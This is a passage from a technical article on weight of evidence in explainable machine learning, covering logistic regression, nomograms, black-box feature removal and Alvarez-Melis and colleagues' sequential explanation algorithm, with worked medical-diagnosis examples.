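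For a continuous measurement such as temperature, probability densities replace the probabilities. Suppose that the temperatures of flu patients follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁, that those of the other patients follow one with mean μ₀, and that both distributions have the same variance σ². The logarithm of a normal density is −(x − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant, which cancels when one density is divided by the other. The weight of a temperature x is therefore

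[(x − μ₀)² − (x − μ₁)²] / 2σ²

Multiplying out the squares eliminates x² and leaves

w(x − m), where w = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ² and m = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2

So the weight changes linearly with temperature and is zero at m, the midpoint of the two class means, which is equally probable in both classes. If the mean is 38.5 °C for flu patients and 37.5 °C for the others, and the variance is 1, then w is 1 per degree and m is 38 °C. A reading of 39 °C has a weight of +1, and a reading of 37 °C has −1.

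If the variances differ, the x² terms do not cancel, so the weight follows a curve. For example, if temperatures vary more among flu patients than among other patients, an unusually low reading can also favour flu.

### Reading a logistic regression

A logistic regression with one feature sets the log-odds equal to b + wx. People often read wx as the feature's evidence for the class, because it is what the feature adds to the log-odds. We can test this reading on the Gaussian example. Given enough patients, a logistic regression would find the same slope, w = 1. Its intercept b would be the prior log-odds minus wm, or −2.2 − 38 = −40.2.

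For a patient with a temperature of 39 °C, wx is 39, which looks like overwhelming evidence of flu. But for a patient with a normal temperature, wx is still 37. Recording the temperature in Fahrenheit also changes wx, although the patient and the prediction stay the same. The prediction stays correct only because the intercept absorbs the difference.

| Temperature | Weight of evidence, w(x − m) | wx in Celsius | wx in Fahrenheit | wx after subtracting the clinic's mean |
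|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.0 °C | −1.0 | 37.0 | 54.8 | −0.6 |
| 37.8 °C | −0.2 | 37.8 | 55.6 | +0.2 |
| 39.0 °C | +1.0 | 39.0 | 56.8 | +1.4 |

A common remedy is to subtract each feature's mean before fitting the model. This gives more sensible numbers, but they are still not weights of evidence. Nine in ten of the clinic's patients do not have flu, so the mean temperature is 37.6 °C, below the 38 °C midpoint of the two class means. A patient at 37.8 °C is warmer than average and gets a positive term, although this temperature is more typical of patients without flu. The mean and the midpoint coincide only when the two classes are equally common. In this model, wx is a weight of evidence only if the feature's zero point is the midpoint of the class means.

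With several features, the intercept combines the prior log-odds with all the products wm, and these can't be separated using the fitted model alone. Finding the weights of evidence also requires the class means from the data. Even then, if the features are dependent within a class, each term may differ from the weight its feature would have on its own.

Yes-or-no features have a similar problem. If 1 stands for a fever and 0 for no fever, a logistic regression on fever alone has a coefficient of 2.77, which is the weight of a fever (+1.39) minus the weight of its absence (−1.39). The term wx is then 2.77 for a patient with a fever and 0 for one without, so a normal temperature seems to provide no evidence. For a cough, the weights are +0.69 and −1.10, and the coefficient is 1.79. To recover these weights, one must subtract 0.61 from the 0 or 1 before multiplying by the coefficient. The midpoint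 of the class means is 0.60, so the midpoint rule is only approximate for such features.

### Nomograms and ExplainD

Several researchers visualized these sums. *Explaining Predictive Model Decisions* (Robnik-Šikonja and Štrumbelj, 2014) groups their methods as ones that exploit additive classifiers, which predict by adding up one contribution per feature.

Možina and colleagues (2004) drew naive Bayes classifiers as nomograms, which are charts for doing a calculation by eye. Each feature has a horizontal line, with its values marked at positions given by their weights. In the clinic, the line for fever would run from −1.39 to +1.39 and the line for cough from −1.10 to +0.69. To make a prediction, the user adds up the positions of the patient's values and finds the total on another scale, which gives the probability.

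A nomogram explains both the whole model and a single prediction, because the length of each feature's line shows how much that feature could matter for any patient. One can also align the features at zero, the point where a value favours neither class, so that anything to the right supports the diagnosis. In a nomogram of a logistic regression, someone must first work out where each feature's zero should be.

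Poulin and colleagues (2006) developed ExplainD, a program that drew each feature's contribution as a bar for or against a decision. Users could change a feature to see how the decision would change and, where possible, look up the training data behind a contribution. This helps users find faults, since a surprising bar may come from a few mislabelled cases. ExplainD was used with naive Bayes, logistic regression and linear support vector machines, which separate two classes by a flat boundary. The bars look alike for all three but have different meanings. In naive Bayes they are weights of evidence, while in a support vector machine they add up to a score that shows which side of the boundary a case lies on, and this score is not generally a log-odds.

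Credit analysts also use "weight of evidence" to mean a way of recoding variables. They divide a variable such as income into bands and replace each band with the logarithm of the ratio of the share of all good borrowers who fall in it to the share of all bad borrowers who do. This is a log likelihood ratio, but analysts usually use it to prepare inputs for a logistic regression rather than to explain a decision.

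### Removing a feature from a black box

Nomograms and ExplainD need a model whose contributions add up. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko removed this restriction in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008). Their method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, including neural networks, and it needs no access to the inner workings of the model. It compares the prediction for a case with the prediction the model would make if it did not know one of the features. The weight of feature i in favour of class y is

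log-odds of y given all the features − log-odds of y given all the features except i

This follows Good's definition of the weight as a change in log-odds. The second term is hard to compute because most models cannot make a prediction with an input missing. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko put every possible value of the feature into the original model in turn and averaged the resulting probabilities, counting each value in proportion to its frequency in the data. For continuous features, they first divided the range into intervals. This approach avoids training an extra model for every feature with that feature left out, each of which might work differently from the model being explained.

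Suppose a black box gives exactly the correct probabilities for the original version of the clinic, in which fever and cough are conditionally independent. Its output is 0.129 for the patient with a fever and no cough, and 0.009 for a patient with neither sign. To remove the fever, we average the two outputs according to how common fever is. Since 26 per cent of all patients have a fever, the average is 0.26 × 0.129 + 0.74 × 0.009, or about 0.040. The log-odds are −1.91 for the patient's original output and −3.17 for the average, so the fever has a weight of 1.26.

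The correct weight is 1.39. The method gives a different weight because its average uses the frequency of fever among all patients, even though this patient is known to have no cough. Only 22 per cent of patients without a cough have a fever, and using that figure would give exactly 1.39. The method also gives the missing cough a weight of −0.96 instead of the correct −1.10. So it is slightly inaccurate even for a perfect model with conditionally independent features.

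Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko also proposed two other ways to compare the predictions. The probability difference is the probability with the feature minus the probability without it. The information difference is the same subtraction applied to the logarithms of the two probabilities. For the patient in the clinic, the choice affects which sign appears more important. (The table uses natural logarithms, where Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko used base 2.)

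| Measure | Fever, for flu | No cough, for flu | Fever, for not flu | No cough, for not flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of evidence | +1.26 | −0.96 | −1.26 | +0.96 |
| Information difference | +1.16 | −0.77 | −0.10 | +0.19 |
| Probability difference | +0.09 | −0.15 | −0.09 | +0.15 |

The fever is the stronger sign by weight of evidence, but the missing cough is stronger by probability difference. Leaving out the missing cough would make the probability of flu 0.28, and a given change in log-odds moves the probability further there than near zero. The information difference is harder to justify here, because it ranks the fever first when explaining flu and the missing cough first when explaining the absence of flu. Swapping the hypothesis and its alternative changes only the sign of a weight of evidence, which seems a good reason to prefer it.

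Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers may output a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which makes the log-odds infinite. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko therefore replaced each probability p with (pN + 1)/(N + n), where N is the number of training cases and n the number of classes. With two classes and 1,000 training cases, a probability of 1 becomes 0.999, which has log-odds of 6.9. With 100 cases, the log-odds are 4.6. The largest weights in such a model therefore depend partly on the size of the training set.

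They trained several kinds of classifier on artificial datasets with known rules, so they knew which features should receive credit. The explanations followed the models closely, and more accurate models tended to give explanations closer to the true rule. Robnik-Šikonja and Štrumbelj later repeated this observation. This is expected because the method explains the model, so it cannot reveal a rule that the model has not learned.

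### When either feature is enough

Removing one feature at a time can go wrong under some rules. Suppose a case belongs to a class when exactly one of two switches is on, each switch is on half the time, and the model has learned this rule well enough to give the correct class a probability of 0.99. If either switch is unknown, the probability falls to 0.5, so each switch has a weight of 4.6. But the weight of both together is also 4.6, since the prior log-odds are zero, so the two separate weights add up to twice the total evidence.

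The opposite error occurs when either of two features is sufficient. In *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions*, Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues (2013) use a dataset with five features that range from 0 to 1. A case belongs to the class if the first feature is above 0.5, the second is above 0.7 or the third is above 0.5. The last two features are irrelevant. If the first and third features are both 0.8 and the second is 0.3, removing either the first or the third does not change the prediction, because the other still guarantees the class. Both therefore receive a weight of zero, the same as the two irrelevant features.

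This would be a serious fault in a medical program. If a patient has positive results on two tests and the model treats either result as conclusive, the doctor will see a confident diagnosis with a contribution of zero for each test. Such redundancy is probably common, since hospitals often repeat tests and record closely related measurements. Kononenko and colleagues warn that such explanations are misleading whenever the features interact in the model. Their method instead averages a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features.

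## The return of weight of evidence in explainable AI (2019–2021)

David Spiegelhalter, who had helped develop the Glasgow balance sheet in the 1980s, was still recommending weights of evidence in 2018, in a keynote talk at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. At a workshop of the same conference a year later, David Alvarez-Melis, Hal Daumé, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach, all then at Microsoft Research, proposed a way to use the weights for classifiers with many features and many classes, in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019). Harmanpreet Kaur of the University of Michigan joined them for a longer version, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, published in October 2021.

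They complained that researchers usually start from a mathematical definition of feature importance and only later, if at all, ask whether the explanations are useful to anyone. They wanted to start from how people explain things to each other.

### Five principles

From the literature on human explanation, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues derived five principles for explanations of a model's predictions.

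The first is that explanations should be contrastive, meaning they should give the reason the model predicted one class instead of another. This idea comes from the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Peter Lipton. Van Fraassen held that a why-question always has a contrast class, a set of alternatives that did not come true. According to *Explanation's Many Contrasts*, explaining a fact roughly means showing what picked it out from that set. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Elizabeth, who opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was to leave the door closed, but not if it was to turn on the air conditioning. Experiments also support the preference for contrast. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), people prefer contrastive explanations for psychological reasons, and not merely because other explanations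 are more complicated. Weight of evidence fits this principle well because calculating a weight requires naming both hypotheses.

Explanations should also be exhaustive, giving a reason for rejecting every alternative. A cough does not fully explain a diagnosis of pneumonia, for example, because many other diseases cause coughs. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues connect this principle with what the philosopher Carl Hempel called a complete explanation. They satisfy the principle by ruling out classes until only the predicted one is left.

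They also take from Hempel the principle that explanations should be modular, or built from several simple statements. They cite his 1962 essay, which *Probabilistic Explanation* describes as the first extended philosophical treatment of statistical explanation. For example, a doctor might first say that a fever points to bronchitis or pneumonia rather than a cold, and then that chills point to pneumonia. Weights of evidence are modular because they add up across features and are separate from the prior log-odds.

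The fourth principle is to use quantities that people can easily understand, because users may otherwise misread an explanation and misuse the model. Here Alvarez-Melis and colleagues rely on the psychological studies suggesting that people think naturally in log-odds. In the 2019 list, the fourth principle was instead that explanations should keep base rates separate from the evidence.

Finally, explanations should include only the most relevant facts, according to Tim Miller's survey of more than 250 publications. When there are many features, a program can show only those whose weights exceed a threshold in absolute value. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues mention a threshold of 2, which they attribute to Good. In natural logarithms, this is a likelihood ratio of about 7.4.

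### Should machines explain things as people do?

The argument from these principles assumes that the characteristics of human explanations are also desirable in machine explanations. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues list this assumption among the limitations of their method. The assumption is a reasonable starting point, since the listener is human. Miller also cites an argument that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect the same kind of explanation from them. But his survey supports only some of the five principles.

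Miller found that people rarely, if ever, expect a complete explanation. They choose one or two causes out of many, mainly by looking at what differs between the fact and the alternative they have in mind. To explain why an animal is a beetle rather than a spider, it is enough to say that it has six legs. Explaining why it is a beetle rather than anything else would require all the causes, which Miller, following Lipton, considers not so useful. It may still be sensible to require exhaustive explanations from a diagnostic program, but for the medical rather than psychological reason that a doctor wants to know it has not overlooked a serious disease.

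Hempel is an odd source for a principle about human habits. He wanted a concept of scientific explanation that did not depend on who was asking, and Miller reports that most researchers no longer accept deductive models like Hempel's as theories of everyday explanation. Short, separate statements may well be easier to follow, but that claim needs its own evidence.

Miller's survey also reports that people tend to find statistical explanations unsatisfying unless they also learn the cause, which counts against the whole approach. A student who asks why she got 50 per cent in an exam will not be content to hear that most students got about 50 per cent. "Fever is nine times as common with flu as with a cold" is also a statistical statement. This objection has a good answer for a naive Bayes classifier, because the model used the ratio to calculate its prediction, so the ratio is part of the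 cause. The answer is weaker for a neural network, because someone has to estimate the ratio with a second model, and the ratio then describes how the network's inputs and outputs are associated, not how the network works.

Some human preferences about explanations would do harm if a machine copied them. In an experiment Miller describes, Tania Lombrozo told participants about a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several. Participants tended to prefer the single disease even when the base rates made the combination more probable. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how persuasive people find it, from its faithfulness to the model. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to make people trust a system or act in some positive way. But it would be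 a bad choice for a doctor trying to decide whether a diagnosis is right.

The principles do offer some protection. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues allow a program to leave out facts only if the shorter explanation is equally faithful to the model. The 2019 principle about base rates is meant to correct a mistake that people make, rather than imitate them. Correcting mistakes seems a better justification for the method than resembling human explanation, but only testing whether users make fewer mistakes can confirm it.

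### The algorithm

The algorithm produces a sequential explanation, which rules out groups of classes step by step until only the predicted class is left. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues introduced it because a single contrast between one disease and a hundred thousand others is unlikely to be informative. The algorithm takes a case, the model's prediction, and a list of features or groups of features. At the start, all k classes remain. It then repeats the following steps:

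1. Choose a subset U of the remaining classes that contains the predicted class. The other remaining classes, U′, are the contrast hypothesis.
2. Calculate the prior log-odds, log [P(U) / P(U′)].
3. For each feature or group in turn, calculate its weight of evidence in favour of U against U′, given the features already considered.
4. Add these weights to get the total weight.
5. Show the user both sets of classes, the prior log-odds, the separate weights and the total.
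6. Rule out the classes in U′. If U contains only the predicted class, stop. Otherwise go back to step 1 with the classes in U.

Step 3 requires likelihoods, which must come from a second model if the classifier does not calculate them.

Grouping features deals with the other problem of size, which is that an image or a detailed health record can produce thousands of separate weights, too many for a person to read. The algorithm can treat a block of pixels or a set of related symptoms as one piece of evidence. The addition rule still holds, because it works for any division of the features.

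Grouping features can also avoid double-counting when they overlap. In the earlier example, the separate weights for fever and chills added up to too much. A group called "temperature" would have the correct weight of 1.95, without any need to divide it between the two signs. But a group can also hide a conflict, such as the one between a fever and a missing cough.

### A two-step example

Suppose a clinic sees only four diseases, two viral and two bacterial. A runny nose and a fever are conditionally independent given the disease.

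| | Flu | Cold | Strep throat | Bacterial pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients out of 1,000 | 200 | 400 | 250 | 150 |
| Share with a runny nose | 50% | 75% | 10% | 10% |
| Share with a fever | 90% | 10% | 60% | 80% |
| Patients with both signs | 90 | 30 | 15 | 12 |

A patient has both signs, and the model predicts flu with a probability of 90/147, or 0.61. The first step explains why the disease is viral rather than bacterial, and the second explains why it is flu rather than a cold. The last column of the next table compares flu with the three other diseases at once. (Because of rounding, some sums are off by 0.01.)

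| | Viral against bacterial | Flu against cold | Flu against all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior log-odds | +0.41 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| Weight of the runny nose | +1.90 | −0.41 | +0.16 |
| Weight of the fever, given the runny nose | −0.81 | +2.20 | +1.68 |
| Total weight | +1.09 | +1.79 | +1.84 |
| Posterior log-odds | +1.49 | +1.10 | +0.46 |

In the single contrast, the runny nose hardly matters. The two steps show that it is strong evidence for a viral disease but moderate evidence against flu once only viral diseases remain. The fever has the opposite pattern. This is an advantage of the sequence, because the single contrast averages these effects together.

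Posterior log-odds of 1.49 correspond to a probability of 0.82 that the disease is viral, and log-odds of 1.10 correspond to a probability of 0.75 that it is flu, given that it is viral. Multiplying the two probabilities again gives the final probability of 0.61.

But the sequence does not answer every question about the alternatives. A doctor who wonders why the model did not predict strep throat will see in the first step that the fever counts against a viral disease, but the fever favours flu over strep throat, with a weight of +0.41. It counts against the viral group only because most patients in that group have colds. The explanation is exhaustive in that it rules out every other disease at some point, but it rules out strep throat as part of a group, in favour of the viral group as a whole.

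Showing only the largest weights would also leave the first step's total unexplained. With a threshold of 2, only the weight for fever in the second step would appear, and the first step would show a total of 1.09 with no features.

### Choosing which classes to rule out

If the classes have natural groups, such as viral and bacterial diseases, the algorithm can use them. Otherwise Alvarez-Melis and colleagues propose choosing the subset U with the highest score:

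score(U) = W(U/U′ : X) − R(U)

X stands for all the patient's features, so the first term is the total weight. R penalizes uneven splits. If n classes remain and U contains u of them, R is proportional to |u − n/2| raised to some power, and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is zero when U contains half of the classes. The penalty discourages subsets that keep nearly all the classes, which would make the explanation long because each step would rule out very few. It also discourages keeping only the prediction, which would bring back the contrast between one class and a large mixed group.

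If every step halves the number of classes, k classes become k/2ᵗ after t steps. One class is left when 2ᵗ = k, so the number of steps is the base-2 logarithm of k. A thousand classes take about 10 steps, and a hundred thousand take about 17.

But the penalty does not guarantee this, because it is never more than 1, while a weight of evidence can be any size. Suppose there are eight equally common classes, and the patient's symptoms have a probability of 0.4 under the predicted class, 0.1 under six others and 0.0001 under the last. The best even split has a weight of 0.85 and no penalty. Ruling out only the last class has a weight of 7.26, so it scores 6.26 even with the maximum penalty. The algorithm therefore uses its first step to rule out one very unlikely class. If the same thing happened at every step, k classes would take k − 1 steps.

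The rule also ignores whether the groups make sense. In the clinic with four diseases, it would choose flu and pneumonia against cold and strep throat, which scores 1.44, over viral against bacterial, which scores 1.09. A doctor would find this a strange first step, but it scores higher partly because pneumonia is the rarest disease and so dilutes the strong evidence for flu the least.

Something similar happens in a real example from the 2021 paper. A random forest sorted news articles into six sections of a website and predicted "business" for one article with a probability of 0.75. The explanation first kept business, social media and world news and ruled out entertainment, lifestyle and technology, with a total weight of 1.96. It then ruled out world news, with a weight of 3.74, and finally social media, with a weight of 0.92. The posterior log-odds at the three steps correspond to probabilities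 of 0.88, 0.98 and 0.87, which multiply to the model's 0.75. Three steps are about as few as halving allows, but it is hard to say what business, social media and world news have in common.

### The demonstrations of 2019

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues illustrated the method with two examples in the workshop paper. The first used a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier and a public dataset of breast tumours. Each tumour had 30 measurements, which they combined into 10 groups, such as one for the mean, standard error and worst value of the cell nuclei's area. The model predicted that one tumour was malignant. The concavity and compactness of its nuclei counted very strongly in favour of malignancy, while the prior log-odds, the radius and the area counted slightly against it.

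As with any naive Bayes classifier, the weights show exactly how the model makes its prediction but are a less reliable guide to the tumour itself. This is because radius and area are nearly the same measurement, yet the model counts both in full, as if they were independent.

The second example was harder. The researchers treated a neural network that classified images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, as a black box. They trained another neural network to estimate the likelihoods and divided each image into 16 groups of pixels, each a 7 by 7 square. In one step, the explanation showed why the classes 4 and 9 were better than 3 and 7. The squares with high weights covered parts of the digit that would be unusual in a 3 or a 7.

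Both explanations look reasonable, but they are only illustrations. The researchers had no correct weights against which to check those for the digits, and they did not test either explanation on users. They wrote that experiments with people should follow.

### What was new

In 2021, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had investigated weight of evidence in the context of interpretability. The 2019 paper had made the narrower claim that nobody had done so for complex machine learning models. Neither claim is correct, since ExplainD displayed the weights of naive Bayes classifiers in 2006, and the method Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published in 2008 worked with neural networks. Even the comparison of groups of classes had a precedent in Pathfinder, which could show the weight for one group of diseases against another.

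The new part was a general procedure for problems with many classes or features. The earlier black-box method explained one class against all the others and gave each feature its own weight. The new algorithm can split many classes into a series of smaller contrasts, and it can combine many features into a few groups whose weights are still additive.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues do not claim that their explanations are always better than others. They name three settings in which they see a clear case for using weights of evidence:

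- **The model is generative.** It already calculates the likelihoods, and even if users cannot access them, estimates are likely to be stable.
- **The model is log-linear, like logistic regression.** The weights may then have a simple formula.
- **The model has more than two classes.** A sequential explanation can then show how the model excluded each group of alternatives.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues divide the total weight in a logistic regression among the features by assuming that the intercept equals the prior log-odds, so that each term wx is a weight of evidence. This assumption was far from true in the earlier example of temperature and flu.

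For other models, they recommend the method only if the likelihoods can be estimated accurately and the intended users of the explanations find log-odds easy to understand. They advise developers to check the second condition through experiments with those users.

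## Computing the weights when features are dependent or classes are many

If a classifier does not compute likelihoods, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate them with a second model. They run the classifier on a set of inputs, record its predictions, and fit a model of how the features are distributed within each predicted class. Fitting this model is the slowest part of their method, but a developer has to do it only once, whereas LIME fits a new model for every prediction.

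The second model learns from predicted classes rather than true ones because its purpose is to explain the classifier. If the classifier wrongly treats a headache as a sign of flu, the weights should show that mistake, even if the clinic's records do not support the link.

### Whether the weights add up to the classifier's log-odds

If the classifier outputs probabilities, the total weight for a case is its posterior log-odds minus the prior log-odds. The second model is needed only to divide this total among the features, and its weights add up to the total only if it reproduces the classifier's probabilities.

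It may fail to do so because a predicted class contains less information than a probability. Suppose half of the clinic's patients have flu during an epidemic, while fever and cough remain as common in each class as before. A perfect classifier gives a patient with both signs a probability of 0.89, one with only a fever 0.57, one with only a cough 0.33 and one with neither 0.08. It therefore predicts flu for exactly the patients with a fever. In the data for the second model, everyone in the flu class has a fever and nobody in the other class does, so the weight of a fever is infinite, or in practice a large number that depends on how the second model smooths its estimates. Yet for a patient with a fever and no cough, the classifier's log-odds are only 0.29.

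One remedy is to count each patient partly in both classes. The patient with a fever and no cough then counts as 0.57 of a flu patient and 0.43 of a patient without flu. Counting everyone this way gives the original likelihoods, with fever in 80 per cent of patients with flu and 20 per cent of those without. The weights are +1.39 for the fever and −1.10 for the absence of a cough, which add up to the classifier's 0.29.

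The second model may also have the wrong form, for example because it ignores dependence between features. An easy check for both problems is to add the weights to the prior log-odds and compare the sum with the classifier's own log-odds. Any difference is a part of the prediction that the explanation gets wrong, and a program could display it next to the weights.

### Ways to estimate the likelihoods

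The simplest choice is naive Bayes, which needs few cases. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest it when fitting a fuller model is infeasible.

Kernel density estimation can capture the dependence between features that naive Bayes ignores. It places a small smooth bump, often a normal curve, on every known case of a class and averages the bumps, so a new case has a high likelihood under that class if many of the class's known cases are nearby. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues recommend it only for data with few dimensions, because the known cases become sparse as features are added. Dividing each of ten features into ten intervals gives ten billion combinations, nearly all of which will be empty in any real dataset.

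The bumps also blur the difference between the classes, which pulls the weights towards zero. *The Gini-Bayes Connection* (2026), which calculates weights of evidence for credit scores, attributes this bias to the smoothing, not to a shortage of data. In the clinic's temperatures, the two class means are one degree apart and the variance is 1. Bumps with a standard deviation of h add h² to the variance, so the weight per degree falls from 1 to 1/(1 + h²). With h = 0.5, a reading of 39 °C has a weight of 0.8 instead of 1. Narrower bumps reduce the bias but make the estimate noisier, because it depends on fewer cases.

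*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), which is about choosing test inputs for neural networks, estimates density from distances. For each class, it finds the radius r of the smallest ball around the new case that contains a fixed share of the class's training cases. Using a share instead of a fixed number keeps the estimates comparable between common and rare classes. In d dimensions, the density is proportional to 1/rᵈ, so the weight of evidence for one class against another would be

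weight = d × log (r₂ / r₁)

where r₁ is the radius for the first class and r₂ the radius for the second. The formula shows why many dimensions cause trouble. With 100 dimensions, a difference of 5 per cent between the radii gives a weight of 4.9, so a small error in a distance can look like very strong evidence.

An autoregressive model predicts each feature from the ones before it, as a language model predicts each word from the preceding text. If the model also takes the class as an input, it outputs the conditional likelihoods that the algorithm needs, provided that the explanation takes the features in the same order. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest such models for text and time series.

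For images, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest neural autoregressive models or normalizing flows. A flow starts from a simple distribution, such as the normal, and learns a series of reversible transformations that turn it into the distribution of the data. To find the likelihood of a whole image, one runs the transformations backwards, takes the density of the resulting point and corrects for how much the transformations stretched or compressed the space. The likelihood of one part is usually much harder to find, because it requires adding up the likelihoods of all the possible images that contain that part. They concede that their method is currently of limited use for such data.

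*Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) shows how to recover a likelihood ratio without densities, by varying how common the classes are. As flu becomes more common, the best prediction for a given patient switches at some point from "not flu" to "flu". The posterior odds are even at that point, so the total weight equals the prior log-odds with the sign reversed. For a patient with a fever and no cough, the prediction switches when 43 per cent of patients have flu. The prior log-odds are then −0.29, so the total weight is +0.29. This method assumes the best possible classifier at every frequency of flu, and finding the weight of one feature would take further classifiers that use only that feature.

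### Double counting and the order of the features

Suppose a hospital records each patient's fever twice, once by the nurse and once copied into the doctor's notes. A neural network trained on these records can learn to ignore the copy and give a feverish patient the correct 0.31 probability of flu. But if the second model, used to compute the weights, is naive Bayes, it will assign +1.39 to each entry, for a total of +2.77, which corresponds to a probability of 0.64. The explanation is then wrong even though the network's prediction is right, whereas a naive Bayes classifier would get the prediction wrong too.

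Grouping features avoids this only where developers notice the overlap. David Heckerman, who worked on Pathfinder, gives an example in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*. The extent and distribution of dead tissue in a lymph node are closely related, so the developers combined them into one feature with four values. Subtler dependencies remained, and Heckerman blamed them for some overconfident diagnoses.

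The chain rule restores the total of +1.39 without any grouping because the second record has a weight of zero. But all of the weight goes to whichever record comes first.

When features overlap only partly, the order can even determine whether a feature counts for or against a class. Suppose a patient's temperature is 39.0 °C by an ear thermometer and 38.5 °C by a forehead thermometer. Each thermometer's readings are distributed as before, with means of 38.5 °C for flu patients and 37.5 °C for the others, and the two readings have a correlation of 0.9 within each class. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the formulas for this kind of model, known as linear discriminant analysis. Given the ear reading, the expected forehead reading is 38.95 °C for a flu patient and 38.85 °C for another patient, with a variance of 0.19 either way. The actual forehead reading of 38.5 °C is closer to 38.85 °C,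 so it counts slightly against flu, although it would count for flu if it were considered first.

| | Ear reading first | Forehead reading first | Treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the ear reading, 39.0 °C | +1.00 | +0.29 | +1.00 |
| Weight of the forehead reading, 38.5 °C | −0.21 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Total weight | +0.79 | +0.79 | +1.50 |

Both orders give correct weights, but the weight of a reading depends on what we already know. A forehead reading of 38.5 °C is evidence of flu if we know nothing else about the patient, but weak evidence against flu if the ear thermometer has already shown 39.0 °C.

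Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest using any known independence between features to choose the order or, if none is known, choosing it at random or sorting the features by weight. A random order is hard to justify to a patient whose forehead reading could have been given a weight of either sign. Sorting gives the same result each time, but it tends to give the most credit to features that were already prominent. Averaging over all orders, as Shapley values do, avoids the choice, but ten features have more than 3.6 million orders.

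### The estimation experiment of 2021

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested how accurately a second model can recover the weights. They generated artificial datasets with different numbers of features and trained a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier on 1,000 cases from each. This classifier computes likelihoods, so the researchers knew the correct weights. They then treated it as a black box and fitted a second model to its outputs on separate sets of cases of varying size.

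They compared the estimated feature weights with the correct ones for ten test inputs. They measured the mean squared error and how well the estimates ranked the features, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both measures improved with more cases and worsened gradually with more features. They concluded that weights can be estimated accurately even in relatively high dimensions.

However, the second model was also Gaussian naive Bayes, so it had the right form. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues chose it to isolate the error from having a limited number of cases, and they warn that other models may give different results. The choice also removes most of the difficulty of high dimensions, because naive Bayes estimates each feature separately, which is easier than estimating, say, 100 features jointly.

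The experiment therefore gives little reason to trust the weights for a neural network. In the example with two thermometers, a naive Bayes model would converge on a total of 1.50 as cases were added, although the correct total is 0.79. Linear discriminant analysis would be a good basis for a harder test, since the correct conditional weights are known even when the features are dependent.

### Three classes and two features

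With more than two classes, adding up the weights can fail even if the features are conditionally independent and every likelihood is exact. Suppose there are three equally probable classes, A, B and C, and two features that are independent within each class. Each feature is present with probability 0.5 in class A, 0.9 in class B and 0.1 in class C.

We can weigh the evidence for A against B and C together. Half of the cases outside A are in B and half are in C, so each feature is present in those cases with probability (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. The probability is also 0.5 in A, so the presence of either feature has a weight of log(0.5/0.5) = 0.

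But when both features are present, A becomes less probable. The probability that both are present is 0.25 in A and (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41 outside A. The total weight is log(0.25/0.41) = −0.49, and the probability of A falls from 0.33 to 0.23.

The missing evidence arises because the mix of classes in the group "not A" changes as features are observed. After the first feature, a case outside A belongs to B with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. The second feature is then present with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, so its weight given the first is log(0.5/0.82), or −0.49. The features are independent within B and within C but dependent in the two classes combined.

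The next table shows the same calculation for each class against the other two.

| Both features present | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each feature alone | 0 | +1.10 | −1.95 |
| Sum of the two weights | 0 | +2.20 | −3.89 |
| Correct total weight | −0.49 | +1.83 | −3.97 |
| Probability calculated from the sum | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Correct probability | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.01 |

The probabilities calculated from the sums add up to 1.16. The error grows with the number of features. With five such features, all present, the probability of A would be 0.05, but each feature would still have a weight of zero.

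Comparing two classes at a time avoids the problem. Each feature has a weight of log(0.5/0.9), or −0.59, for A against B, and log(0.5/0.1), or +1.61, for A against C. The totals of −1.18 and +3.22 are exactly right, and they show that the features moderately favor B over A and strongly favor A over C. These two effects cancelled out in the weight of zero.

Using all the other classes together as the contrast hypothesis simplifies the calculations, because their posterior probability is one minus that of the class. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) does so explicitly for this reason. This is harmless for a total weight. But the formulas in Le, Miller and colleagues' *Towards the New XAI* (2024), a study of house prices in three classes, add up the weights of single features against both other classes, which can cause the error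 described here.

Sequential explanations have the same difficulty whenever a step involves a group of two or more classes. The algorithm handles this correctly if it updates the mix of classes in each group after every feature. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also allow a shortcut that replaces the conditional likelihoods with single-feature likelihoods. This shortcut can be wrong for groups of classes even if the features are independent within every class.

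### The dispute over independence

Researchers on expert systems argued about this problem in the 1980s. In 1976, Duda, Hart and Nilsson proposed that a program update the odds of a hypothesis by multiplying them by one likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. PROSPECTOR, a program for mineral exploration, used this scheme. The scheme assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

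In 1981 Pednault, Zucker and Muresan argued that if there are three or more hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and these assumptions hold for every hypothesis, then no evidence can change any of their probabilities.

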